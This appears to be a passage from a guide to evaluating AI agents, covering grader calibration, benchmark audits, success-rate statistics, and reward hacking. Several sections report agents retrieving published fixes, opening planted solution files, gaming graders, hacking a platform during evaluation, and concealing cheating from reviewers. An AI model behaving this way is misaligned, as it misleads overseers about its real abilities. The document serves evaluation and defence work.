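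A grader can also give partial credit. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026), a grading model awards up to 100 points for completing the goal and, separately, up to 100 for following the instructions in a stored skill. In one task, the agent has to repair a script written for outdated software. The goal score has 12 items, including 10 points for downloading the right version of a model. The instruction score covers matters such as using the current command names. Separate scores help to locate a problem, since an agent can complete the goal while ignoring the skill's instructions.

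Partial credit is useful during development because it can show progress on tasks the agent still fails, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to use the result. In the script task, an agent could score about 90 points for the goal and still download the wrong version. A sales report with nine of ten regions correct might also score 90%, but the owner couldn't send it to a client. One solution is to require a pass on every essential check and use points only for the rest. Cao and colleagues applied the same principle to conduct, so an agent could not make up for a broken rule with good work elsewhere.

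Evaluators also have to decide whether to grade the outcome, the transcript, or both. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid methods that the designers did not foresee. But some steps, such as getting a customer's consent to a refund, matter regardless of the outcome and show up only in the transcript. It makes sense to judge success by the outcome and check the transcript for a short list of required and forbidden actions.

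### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Companies use coding benchmarks to compare products and to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a faulty grader can do real damage. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem edition of the software benchmark SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and that 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark in which agents add features to real software projects.

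It withdrew that recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% are broken. OpenAI published the audit on July 8, 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). By then, leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

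The audit began with an automated filter that read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times inside the project's own code, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby files settled an apparent ambiguity. A researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined every flagged task and formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases.

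OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests require details of the code that the prompt never mentions, so they reject solutions that work.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for a single space and the hidden test expected two.

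Agents can still pass some broken tasks. If no agent could pass the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review found broken, the highest possible score would be 72.6%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 56 of them. By the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Some of those passes probably came from tests that checked too little. In others, the model may have guessed a missing requirement or already known the original solution.

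Lenient tests may be more common than the audit suggests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, had already described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which lenient tests were a leading problem. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the tests came from a version of the software with a known bug, so an agent had to reproduce the bug to pass. The post relies on analysis by Claude rather than a panel of engineers like OpenAI's, but its random sample could include tasks that had not looked suspicious.

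OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, but it did not name a replacement. The tests in SWE-Bench Pro came from the history of real projects, where programmers had written them to confirm one change and could settle any ambiguity by talking to each other.

### How a CORE-Bench score rose from 42% to 95%

In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the correction affected the tasks. CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific papers, also has one model's scores from before and after its grading was corrected. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then tried the model in a different scaffold, Claude Code, and examined its remaining failures. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, confirmed the results on December 3, 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5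 with Claude Code)*. Switching to Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%, with two failures left among 44 tasks.

So the scaffold accounted for 36 of the 53 points and the grading for 17. But Claude Opus 4.1 did worse in the new scaffold, scoring 42% in Claude Code compared with 51% in the old one.

The grading faults came from a sensible attempt to allow for variation between runs. The benchmark accepted any answer within the range expected from three earlier runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, only that number was accepted, so the grader would reject 96.12 if the runs had produced 96.124991. Other questions had more than one reasonable answer, and one task required a dataset that was no longer online.

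Carlini and Kapoor concentrated on failed tasks. Reviewing failures can find tasks wrongly marked as failed but not tasks wrongly marked as passed, so it can only raise the score. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later used a model to search the transcripts of both failed and passed tasks, and people checked what it flagged. For each failure, they asked whether the agent had done the work correctly. For each pass, they asked whether it had run the paper's code properly and computed the right quantity. They also looked for tasks where the answer was already available in a file.

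The team found 15 tasks with errors and 20 in which an agent could get the answer from existing files without reproducing the paper. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the 45 needed attention. Of the 15 errors, seven were in the grading, four made the task unsolvable, three were in the question and one was in the answer key, which gave the lowest value on a graph when the question asked for the highest. The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90% in Claude Code and the best agent scored 100%, so agents really had come close to solving this kind of task.

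Most of these faults were invisible when the benchmark was new. The best agents scored about 20%, and many got stuck installing software, long before they could give a correct answer in the wrong format or come across a shortcut. One task had given the same answer in all three of the creators' runs. Only after several agents had failed it without making any visible mistake did the creators discover that its answer could vary. For the company with the reporting agent, this means a grader that worked well in month 1 may not work well in month 6, when a stronger agent reaches parts of the task that the old one never did.

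### Calibrating a model grader

Audits find faulty tasks. Calibration measures how often a grader gives the wrong verdict, by comparing it with people who grade the same trials. The company could calibrate a model grader as follows:

1. Write down what counts as success, with separate questions for separate qualities, such as correct figures and a clear summary. Anthropic suggests grading each quality in its own model call and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence.
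2. Draw a random sample of trials and ask two people to grade them without seeing the model's verdicts. Where they disagree, they settle the case or clarify the criterion.
3. Count how many of the true successes the model passed. This share is s. Then count how many of the true failures it passed, which gives f.
4. Read the cases where the model was wrong, improve its instructions and measure s and f again on new trials. The old ones no longer give a fair test, because the instructions now fit them.

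The overall agreement rate can't replace s and f. If 90 of 100 sampled trials are successes, a grader that passes every trial agrees with the human labels 90% of the time but misses every failure.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides a real example from outside agent testing. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to measure how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raised similar points. On 164 pairs with human labels, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs, so s was 87%. It wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so f was 3%. The researchers then relied on these rates for 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for such pairs, and they acknowledged that they had not tested this.

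### Correcting a success rate for grading errors

With s and f in hand, the company can estimate how many trials really succeeded. Let p be the true success rate and q the rate that the grader reports. True successes make up a share p of all trials, and the grader passes a fraction s of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − p, and it passes a fraction f of those. Adding the two kinds of pass gives

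q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

The formula makes sense only if s is greater than f, meaning the grader passes good work more often than bad work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for any score from a model grader.

Suppose the company's grader never rejects a good report, so s = 1. In month 1 it passes 5% of bad reports, and in month 6 it passes 40%. The agent may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work, or its mistakes may have become harder to spot in a more polished report. The true rates are then

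month 1: p = (0.60 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 58%

month 6: p = (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 67%.

| Out of 200 trials (invented figures) | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes reported by the grader | 120 | 160 |
| True successes | 116 | 133 |
| Failures that the grader passed | 4 | 27 |

The agent has improved by about 9 points, not 20. The share of passing reports that were wrong also rose, from about one in 30 in month 1 to one in six in month 6. This is the more immediate problem for the owner, who is wondering whether to stop reading the reports.

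Almost all of this distortion comes from the change in f. If s and f stay constant, then by the formula for q, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by s − f. With f at 5% in both months, a reported rise of 20 points would mean a true rise of 21. A steady grader with known flaws is therefore better for tracking progress than one that is more accurate on average but drifts.

The direction of the error also depends on how good the agent is. In Lee and colleagues' example, a grader has s = 90% and f = 30%. When the true success rate is below 75%, the failures it wrongly passes outnumber the successes it wrongly rejects, so it overstates the rate. Above 75%, the reverse is true and it understates the rate.

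The correction depends on accurate estimates of s and f. Imagine that the company's month-6 sample contains 20 truly failed reports and that the grader passed 8 of them. That gives f = 40%, but because there are so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. The true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 75%, so the agent might have got worse since month 1. The company especially needs more labelled failures, because f can't be estimated from successes. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a grader with s = 90% and f = 30% passes 30% of trials. Even with unlimited graded trials, it takes about 200 human labels to narrow the interval for the true rate to 10 percentage points.

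A weak grader makes this worse. As s and f get closer, the formula divides by a smaller number, which magnifies every error in the estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can become unstable for this reason. It adds that evaluators can reuse a calibration for a different model only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on that model's work. In the company's case, those rates have changed. If the company applied the month-1 value of f to the month-6 results, it would estimate the true success rate at 79% instead of 67%. It therefore needs to label a new sample whenever it substantially changes the agent.

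## Passing without doing the work

Even a perfectly calibrated grader will pass an agent that copied its totals from a finished sales report left in the records folder, because the totals are correct. But the pass is no evidence that the agent could prepare next quarter's report, when there will be no finished report to copy.

Copying the report is a shortcut, a way to pass without doing the work the task was meant to test. Researchers also call this cheating or reward hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, distinguishes two kinds. Solution contamination occurs when the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, such as the finished report. Grader gaming occurs when the agent exploits a weakness in the scoring, for example by filling in only the cells the grader reads.

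### What counts as a shortcut

CAISI defines cheating by what the evaluators meant to measure. The *Background* to its findings explains that it doesn't matter whether the agent broke a stated rule or should have known better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses a narrower definition, counting only actions that go outside the task's scope or break its rules. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

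A false pass can come from an ordinary mistake as well as from a shortcut. If the grader checks only the grand total, an agent that accidentally swaps two regions will still pass, and the grader is at fault for missing the error. An agent that fills in the grand total and invents the regional figures will also pass, but it has taken a shortcut. Hidden tests can't separate these cases by themselves, so someone has to look at what the agent did. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in programming tasks, warns that code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may simply contain a bug.

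Faulty tasks can also lower scores. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that when the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 repaired its 28 faulty tasks, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents and the ranking hardly changed. Closing a shortcut, by contrast, usually lowers scores, and it can change the ranking if some agents used it more than others.

An unexpected solution is a shortcut only if the agent skips the work, though some cases, such as Claude Opus 4.5's ticket upgrade, are borderline. A model that memorised an answer during training may repeat it without taking any suspicious action. Evaluators cannot detect this from the transcript or prevent it by blocking network access, so they need new tasks. An agent can still look up an answer during a trial, even if the benchmark came out after the model.

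### Looking up a published fix

The hardest cases involve agents with internet access. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with network access so that agents could install the software they needed. It found that OpenAI's o3 used that access to read newer versions of the library it was supposed to repair, which already contained the fix.

The benchmark uses old bugs as stand-ins for new ones, which have no published fix. Passes that o3 got by looking up the published fix are therefore invalid as a measure of whether it can fix new bugs, and CAISI classes them as cheating. That doesn't mean the agent misbehaved. A sensible programmer would also look up the fix, and a customer with a broken program would be glad of it. CAISI also found that its prompts for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, had never told agents not to look up the answers.

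Finding a solution online could be legitimate in an evaluation of whether an agent can resolve a problem with everything available to it. Evaluators need to decide what they are measuring before they see the scores. Under Terminal-Bench's leaderboard rules, a trial scores zero if the agent found the solution online, even though the network is open.

Some attempted shortcuts can't affect the score. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 often tried to read answer files that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that the label was debatable. It makes sense to count attempts and successful shortcuts separately, because only successful ones inflate the score.

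The scaffold can also supply the answer. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues examined ForgeCode, which led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with a score of 81.8%. On two tasks, the scaffold gave the model an instruction file containing the exact answer. When the researchers replaced all trials that referred to such files with results from the next-best entry using the same model, ForgeCode's score fell to 71.7% and it dropped to 14th place. They call the inclusion of answers cheating by the developer, but according to Terminal-Bench, ForgeCode's agent had downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in the file. Either way, the original score did not measure what the model and scaffold could do on their own.

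### BenchJack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a program called BenchJack that uses a coding agent to search benchmarks for possible shortcuts. They began with reported incidents and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes:

- poor separation between the agent and the grader
- answers that the agent can reach during the trial
- a grader that runs code or commands supplied by the agent
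- a model grader that obeys instructions hidden in the agent's work
- text matching that accepts superficial resemblance
- gaps in the scoring logic
- trust in results that the agent could have altered
- more permissions than the task requires

BenchJack first maps how a benchmark runs and where its grader handles anything the agent could have influenced. It then looks for the eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit that aims for the highest score without solving any task. The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a tested model, so a high score directly proves that the benchmark is exploitable.

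Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, an exploit passed nearly every task. The total is a poor guide to severity because most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. One failure to separate the agent from the grader can expose every task, so it can distort the overall score far more than dozens of task-specific bugs.

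The researchers then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack soon found new ones. After one round of repairs, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others had problems in their basic design, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, which a patch couldn't fix. On the four sounder benchmarks, up to three rounds of repairs cut the share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though a more capable agent might still find exploits that BenchJack missed.

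### Do ordinary agents take shortcuts?

BenchJack had the benchmark's code and instructions to find a way around it. An ordinary agent doesn't have the same access to the grader or the same goal, so a benchmark being exploitable doesn't mean that any published score is wrong.

CAISI's figures support this objection, at least for models up to 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, where BenchJack could pass almost every task, agents succeeded by looking up newer code in only 0.1% of CAISI's logs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. The rates of successful cheating were 0.3% on Cybench and 4.8% on an internal set of tasks about attacking vulnerable software. These are minimums, because the search tool may have missed cases. Failed attempts were far more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, but none succeeded.

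METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On RE-Bench, the agent could see the whole scoring function, which may have both suggested cheating and made it easier. The tasks were also harder and the scaffold was different. METR pays its human testers for good scores, yet knew of only one who had taken a comparable shortcut.

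A later audit by Stein and colleagues found cheating in 3.4% of 464 successful Cybench runs, about four times earlier estimates. Every model analysed in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat in some of them. GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI staff check transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of the institute's published results.

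Other researchers plant a shortcut and count how often agents take it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put a folder with the reference solution and the tests into the environment of all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Software recorded whenever an agent opened one of the files, so nobody had to interpret a transcript. Each agent attempted each task once under each of five prompts, three of which appear here:

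| Model | No warning | Vague warning about a vulnerability | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The no-warning figures are hard to interpret because a note in the folder described the files as reference solutions and tests but did not forbid reading them. In one no-warning trial, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. The second column is more informative because those agents were told to avoid unintended solutions. Agents tended to open the files more often on harder tasks, and usually in the first half of a trial.

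*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports even higher rates. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 76.1% of the time, and five of the seven agents cheated more than half the time. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.8%. But a model's cheating rate depends on the test. Roth and colleagues gave four of their models two other tests. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in one, where it was impossible to pass without violating the specification, and on at most 2% in the other. Of the four, GLM-5.2 took the planted shortcut most often but cheated least on the impossible tasks.

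### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Planted shortcuts are easy to find, so they don't show how much ordinary benchmark scores are inflated. Evaluators can measure that inflation by running the same tasks with a known shortcut open and then closed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, did this for SWE-Bench Pro.

Cursor first had an auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the transcript but not the verdict. It concluded that the model had found the published fix on the web in 57% of trials and in the project's stored history in 9%. In 63% of the successful trials, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

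The team then removed the history and blocked network access except to sites that supply software packages. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87.1 points, but closing the shortcuts lowered its score by only 14 points. The model apparently could have solved most of those tasks itself but looked up the answers anyway. Retrieval may also explain some passes on the tasks that OpenAI found broken in its audit, since a copied fix meets requirements that are missing from the prompt.

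Cursor sells a model that competes with Claude, and the post recommends private benchmarks such as the company's own. However, Cursor's Composer 2.5 lost the most of any model in the study, so the results don't simply favor the company. The drop in scores is firmer evidence than the 63%, because it comes from the benchmark's tests, while the 63% comes from an auditor for which Jain gives no error rate. Some of the drop may not be due to shortcuts, since agents in the stricter set-up also lost legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. Jain adds that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more when told to keep working without stopping.

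The most important result for tracking an agent over time comes from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with the shortcuts open but only 6.0 points higher with them closed, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5 also went from slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 in the ordinary set-up to almost three points behind it in the strict one.

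Jain concludes that newer models cheat far more than older ones. The Claude models in the study fit that conclusion, but the GPT models showed no similar increase. AISI found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating, and suspects that training methods also matter.

### Scoring a trial that used a shortcut

Suppose a review of the company's month-6 transcripts finds that the agent copied the finished report in 20 of its 160 passing trials. The success rate is 80% if the company counts those 20 trials as passes, 70% if it counts them as failures, and 78% (140 of 180) if it excludes them.

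How an evaluator scores cheating attempts can greatly change the result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

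Counting shortcuts as failures is the cautious rule for deciding whether to trust an agent's work, but it can badly underestimate what the agent can do. If Cursor had marked every retrieved fix as a failure, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% instead of the 73% it achieved when it had to do the work. Dropping the trials is also risky, since agents may cheat more on hard tasks, which would leave a set that is too easy. The best solution is to close the shortcut and rerun the affected tasks.

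### Defences

The grader should run where the agent can't reach it. SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before grading, which blocked every attempt CAISI saw to alter them. Restoring the files did not stop BenchJack, because the grader still accepted results produced inside the agent's container. It is safer to copy the agent's finished files into a new environment and have the grader compute the results there. Roth and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. This is a good reason to keep both grading code and outside networks out of an agent's reach.

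Hidden tests help catch answers written to fit the visible tests. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests tests that check different values from those the agent can see. For example, the company could change some sales figures in a second copy of the records, so that an agent that had stored the old totals would fail.

Restricting internet access blocks many shortcuts at once but can also remove legitimate help. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, while its cybersecurity evaluations allow package installation and a list of approved sites. Even a short list of exceptions can leave a shortcut open. Cursor's strict set-up still allowed agents to download packages, and o3 had used a package manager to get a repaired version of the library it was meant to fix. Jain calls the restriction a best-effort control.

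Clear rules take little effort to write and make the results fairer. Without them, an agent that guesses a shortcut is unwanted and avoids it scores lower than one that uses it. Their effectiveness varies. Banning the specific folder almost eliminated the behaviour in four of Roth and colleagues' five agents, but evaluators can't ban a shortcut they don't know about. The warning prompt in *BAITBENCH* lowered the cheating rate by only about 6 points. Evaluators therefore have to enforce the rules as well as state them.

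Evaluators review transcripts to find shortcuts they didn't anticipate. CAISI used several models as reviewers and deliberately made the early versions too suspicious, then had people check what they flagged. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count. But no reviewer finds everything. METR searched one set of runs for suspiciously high scores and also had a model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, the model alone found two more, and the score search alone found one.

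Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a substitute for review. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning. Review also becomes harder if an agent recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

The company can combine these defences by keeping two versions of its test. The first includes a file labelled as the finished report and records whether the agent opens it, which shows whether the agent takes an obvious shortcut when it has the chance. The second omits the file and blocks network access, and the company uses its success rate for month-to-month comparisons. If a transcript review finds a new shortcut in month 6, the company should close it and rerun both the current agent and the month-1 agent, since the month-1 score may have depended on that shortcut.

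## Estimating a success rate from repeated trials

Suppose the company has repaired its grader and closed the shortcuts, so every verdict is correct. In month 6 the agent passes 160 of 200 trials. That 80% is still an estimate, because another 200 trials or a different set of 50 tasks would give a slightly different number.

### What a success rate estimates

The agent has some chance pᵢ of passing task i, perhaps 95% with tidy sales records and 40% with messy ones. The 50 tasks in the test represent a much larger population, all the reports the company might ask for. The success rate p is the average of pᵢ over that population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats test questions as a random draw from a population nobody sees in full.

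The success rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that passes one task 20% of the time and another 80% of the time. If the harder task comes up three times as often, the success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%.

A measured rate is uncertain for two reasons. The agent behaves randomly, so it may pass a task three times out of four today and twice tomorrow. The choice of tasks is also partly luck, since another 50 might include more messy records. With m tasks and n trials of each, the variance of the measured rate (its average squared distance from the true one) is

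variance = τ²/m + w/(mn).

Here τ² is the variance of pᵢ from task to task, and w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how unpredictable a single trial is once the task is known. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but running more trials of the same tasks shrinks only w/(mn). Even with infinitely many trials, τ²/m would remain, because we would know the agent's exact success rate on these 50 tasks but not on others.

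If the company only needs these 50 reports, it can ignore τ²/m. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving theory test with published questions. But the owner wants to know about next quarter's reports, so both terms matter. The formula also assumes the tasks are a fair sample. If the company wrote all 50 from tidy records, running more trials won't show how the agent handles messy ones.

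### pass@k and pass^k

For a task with success chance pᵢ and independent trials, all k trials succeed with probability pᵢᵏ (pass^k), and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ (pass@k). The benchmark figure is the average over tasks. Two agents that both score 80% on 50 tasks can look completely different:

| Agent | Success rate | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every task four times in five | 80% | 41% | 99.8% |
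| Always passes 40 tasks and never the other 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The agent that always passes the same 40 tasks is easier to delegate to. Once the company knows which kinds of report it gets wrong, a person can do those. The other agent gets one report in five wrong, and the failures could be in any kind of report.

Nobody knows pᵢ exactly, so evaluators estimate both measures from n trials of each task, of which c succeed. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, give these formulas:

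pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The pass^k formula therefore gives the share of all groups of k trials that contain only successes. For example, four trials of a task form six pairs. If the agent passes three of the four trials, three of the pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. The method needs at least k trials of each task.

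Putting the measured rate c/n into pᵢᵏ or 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ instead gives a biased estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show this for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and it is also true of pass^k. For example, if the agent passes a task half the time, the true pass^4 is 6%, but the estimate (c/4)⁴ from four trials averages 17%.

Raising the overall success rate to the power k is a worse mistake. In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, and 0.61⁸ is only 2%. Its measured pass^8 was about 25%, because it passed some tasks nearly every time. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so passes three in a row 42% of the time. This calculation is correct for a single task, or for an agent with the same success rate on every task.

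Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, and it is not much help if they have to check every attempt to find out. Chen and colleagues tested an early code-writing model that solved 37.7% of programming problems at the first attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the benchmark's own tests to choose an attempt, but only 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.

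The calculations assume that trials of the same task are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) warns that a shared influence on the trials breaks this assumption and distorts both measures. For example, if the provider's service is slow one afternoon, all four trials of a task could fail together, so it helps to run them at different times.

### The margin of error

A trial scores 1 or 0, and the variance of such a score is p(1 − p). This splits into the two parts already described:

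p(1 − p) = τ² + w.

The within-task correlation, r, is the share that comes from differences between tasks, so τ² = r·p(1 − p) and w = (1 − r)·p(1 − p). Putting these into the formula for the variance of the measured rate and taking the square root gives its standard error:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/(mn) × (1 + (n − 1)r) ].

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate. The naive calculation sets r = 0, which treats all 200 trials as unrelated. The standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points, and the interval is 80% plus or minus 5.5 points. If r = 0.6, the last factor is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, the standard error rises to 4.7 points, and the interval widens to plus or minus 9.3 points. The 200 trials then give about the same precision as 71 independent ones.

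A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question and measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests research across several documents. The lowest came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, where it was right only 6.6% of the time. The two agents that score 80% are at the extremes. The agent that passes every task four times in five has r = 0 and a margin of 5.5 points, while the one that always passes the same 40 tasks has r = 1 and a margin of 11.1 points, because repeating its trials adds no information.

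The next table shows what the company would get from different designs, still with an 80% success rate and r = 0.6:

| Design | Total trials | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 trial each | 50 | ±11.1 points |
| 50 tasks, 4 trials each | 200 | ±9.3 points |
| 50 tasks, 16 trials each | 800 | ±8.8 points |
| 100 tasks, 2 trials each | 200 | ±7.0 points |
| 200 tasks, 1 trial each | 200 | ±5.5 points |

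Quadrupling the trials from 200 to 800 gains half a point, while spreading the original 200 over more tasks gains almost four. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using all the available tasks before adding trials. This recommendation doesn't account for the cost of writing agent tasks, which can be much higher than the cost of running them. Also, pass^k can't be estimated for k above 1 with only one trial per task.

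If the company cares only about its 50 existing tasks, the naive formula is wrong in the opposite direction and makes the margin too large. Only the agent's randomness matters then, so the margin is 3.5 points, not 5.5. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports such a gap for a small coding agent run eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only 35 could change the score from one run to the next. For a session of 512 trials, the naive formula gave a standard deviation of 1.75 points, while the variation within tasks implied 1.01. The check of running the same agent twice also becomes stricter. For the month-1 agent, with 60% success and r = 0.6, the two scores should usually fall within about 6 points of each other, not 10.

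The company can calculate the standard error without estimating r. It averages the four trials of each task, then divides the standard deviation of the 50 averages by √50. If several tasks share something important, such as the same customer database, the company needs to group them and use a formula that accounts for the groups. Miller calls the result a clustered standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one.

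All these intervals rely on averages following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known success rates. With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. If an agent passes 20 tasks out of 20, the usual formula gives 100% plus or minus zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent results, runs from 84% to 100%. A perfect score on a short test is therefore weak evidence, especially about rare and serious failures. When questions came in groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. The company's margin of 9.3 points is probably a little too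 small for the same reason.

### How much scores vary from run to run

Developers often publish benchmark scores from a single run, with one trial per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such scores vary by chance. They tested three models in two scaffolds, each at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token). Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 trials in total.

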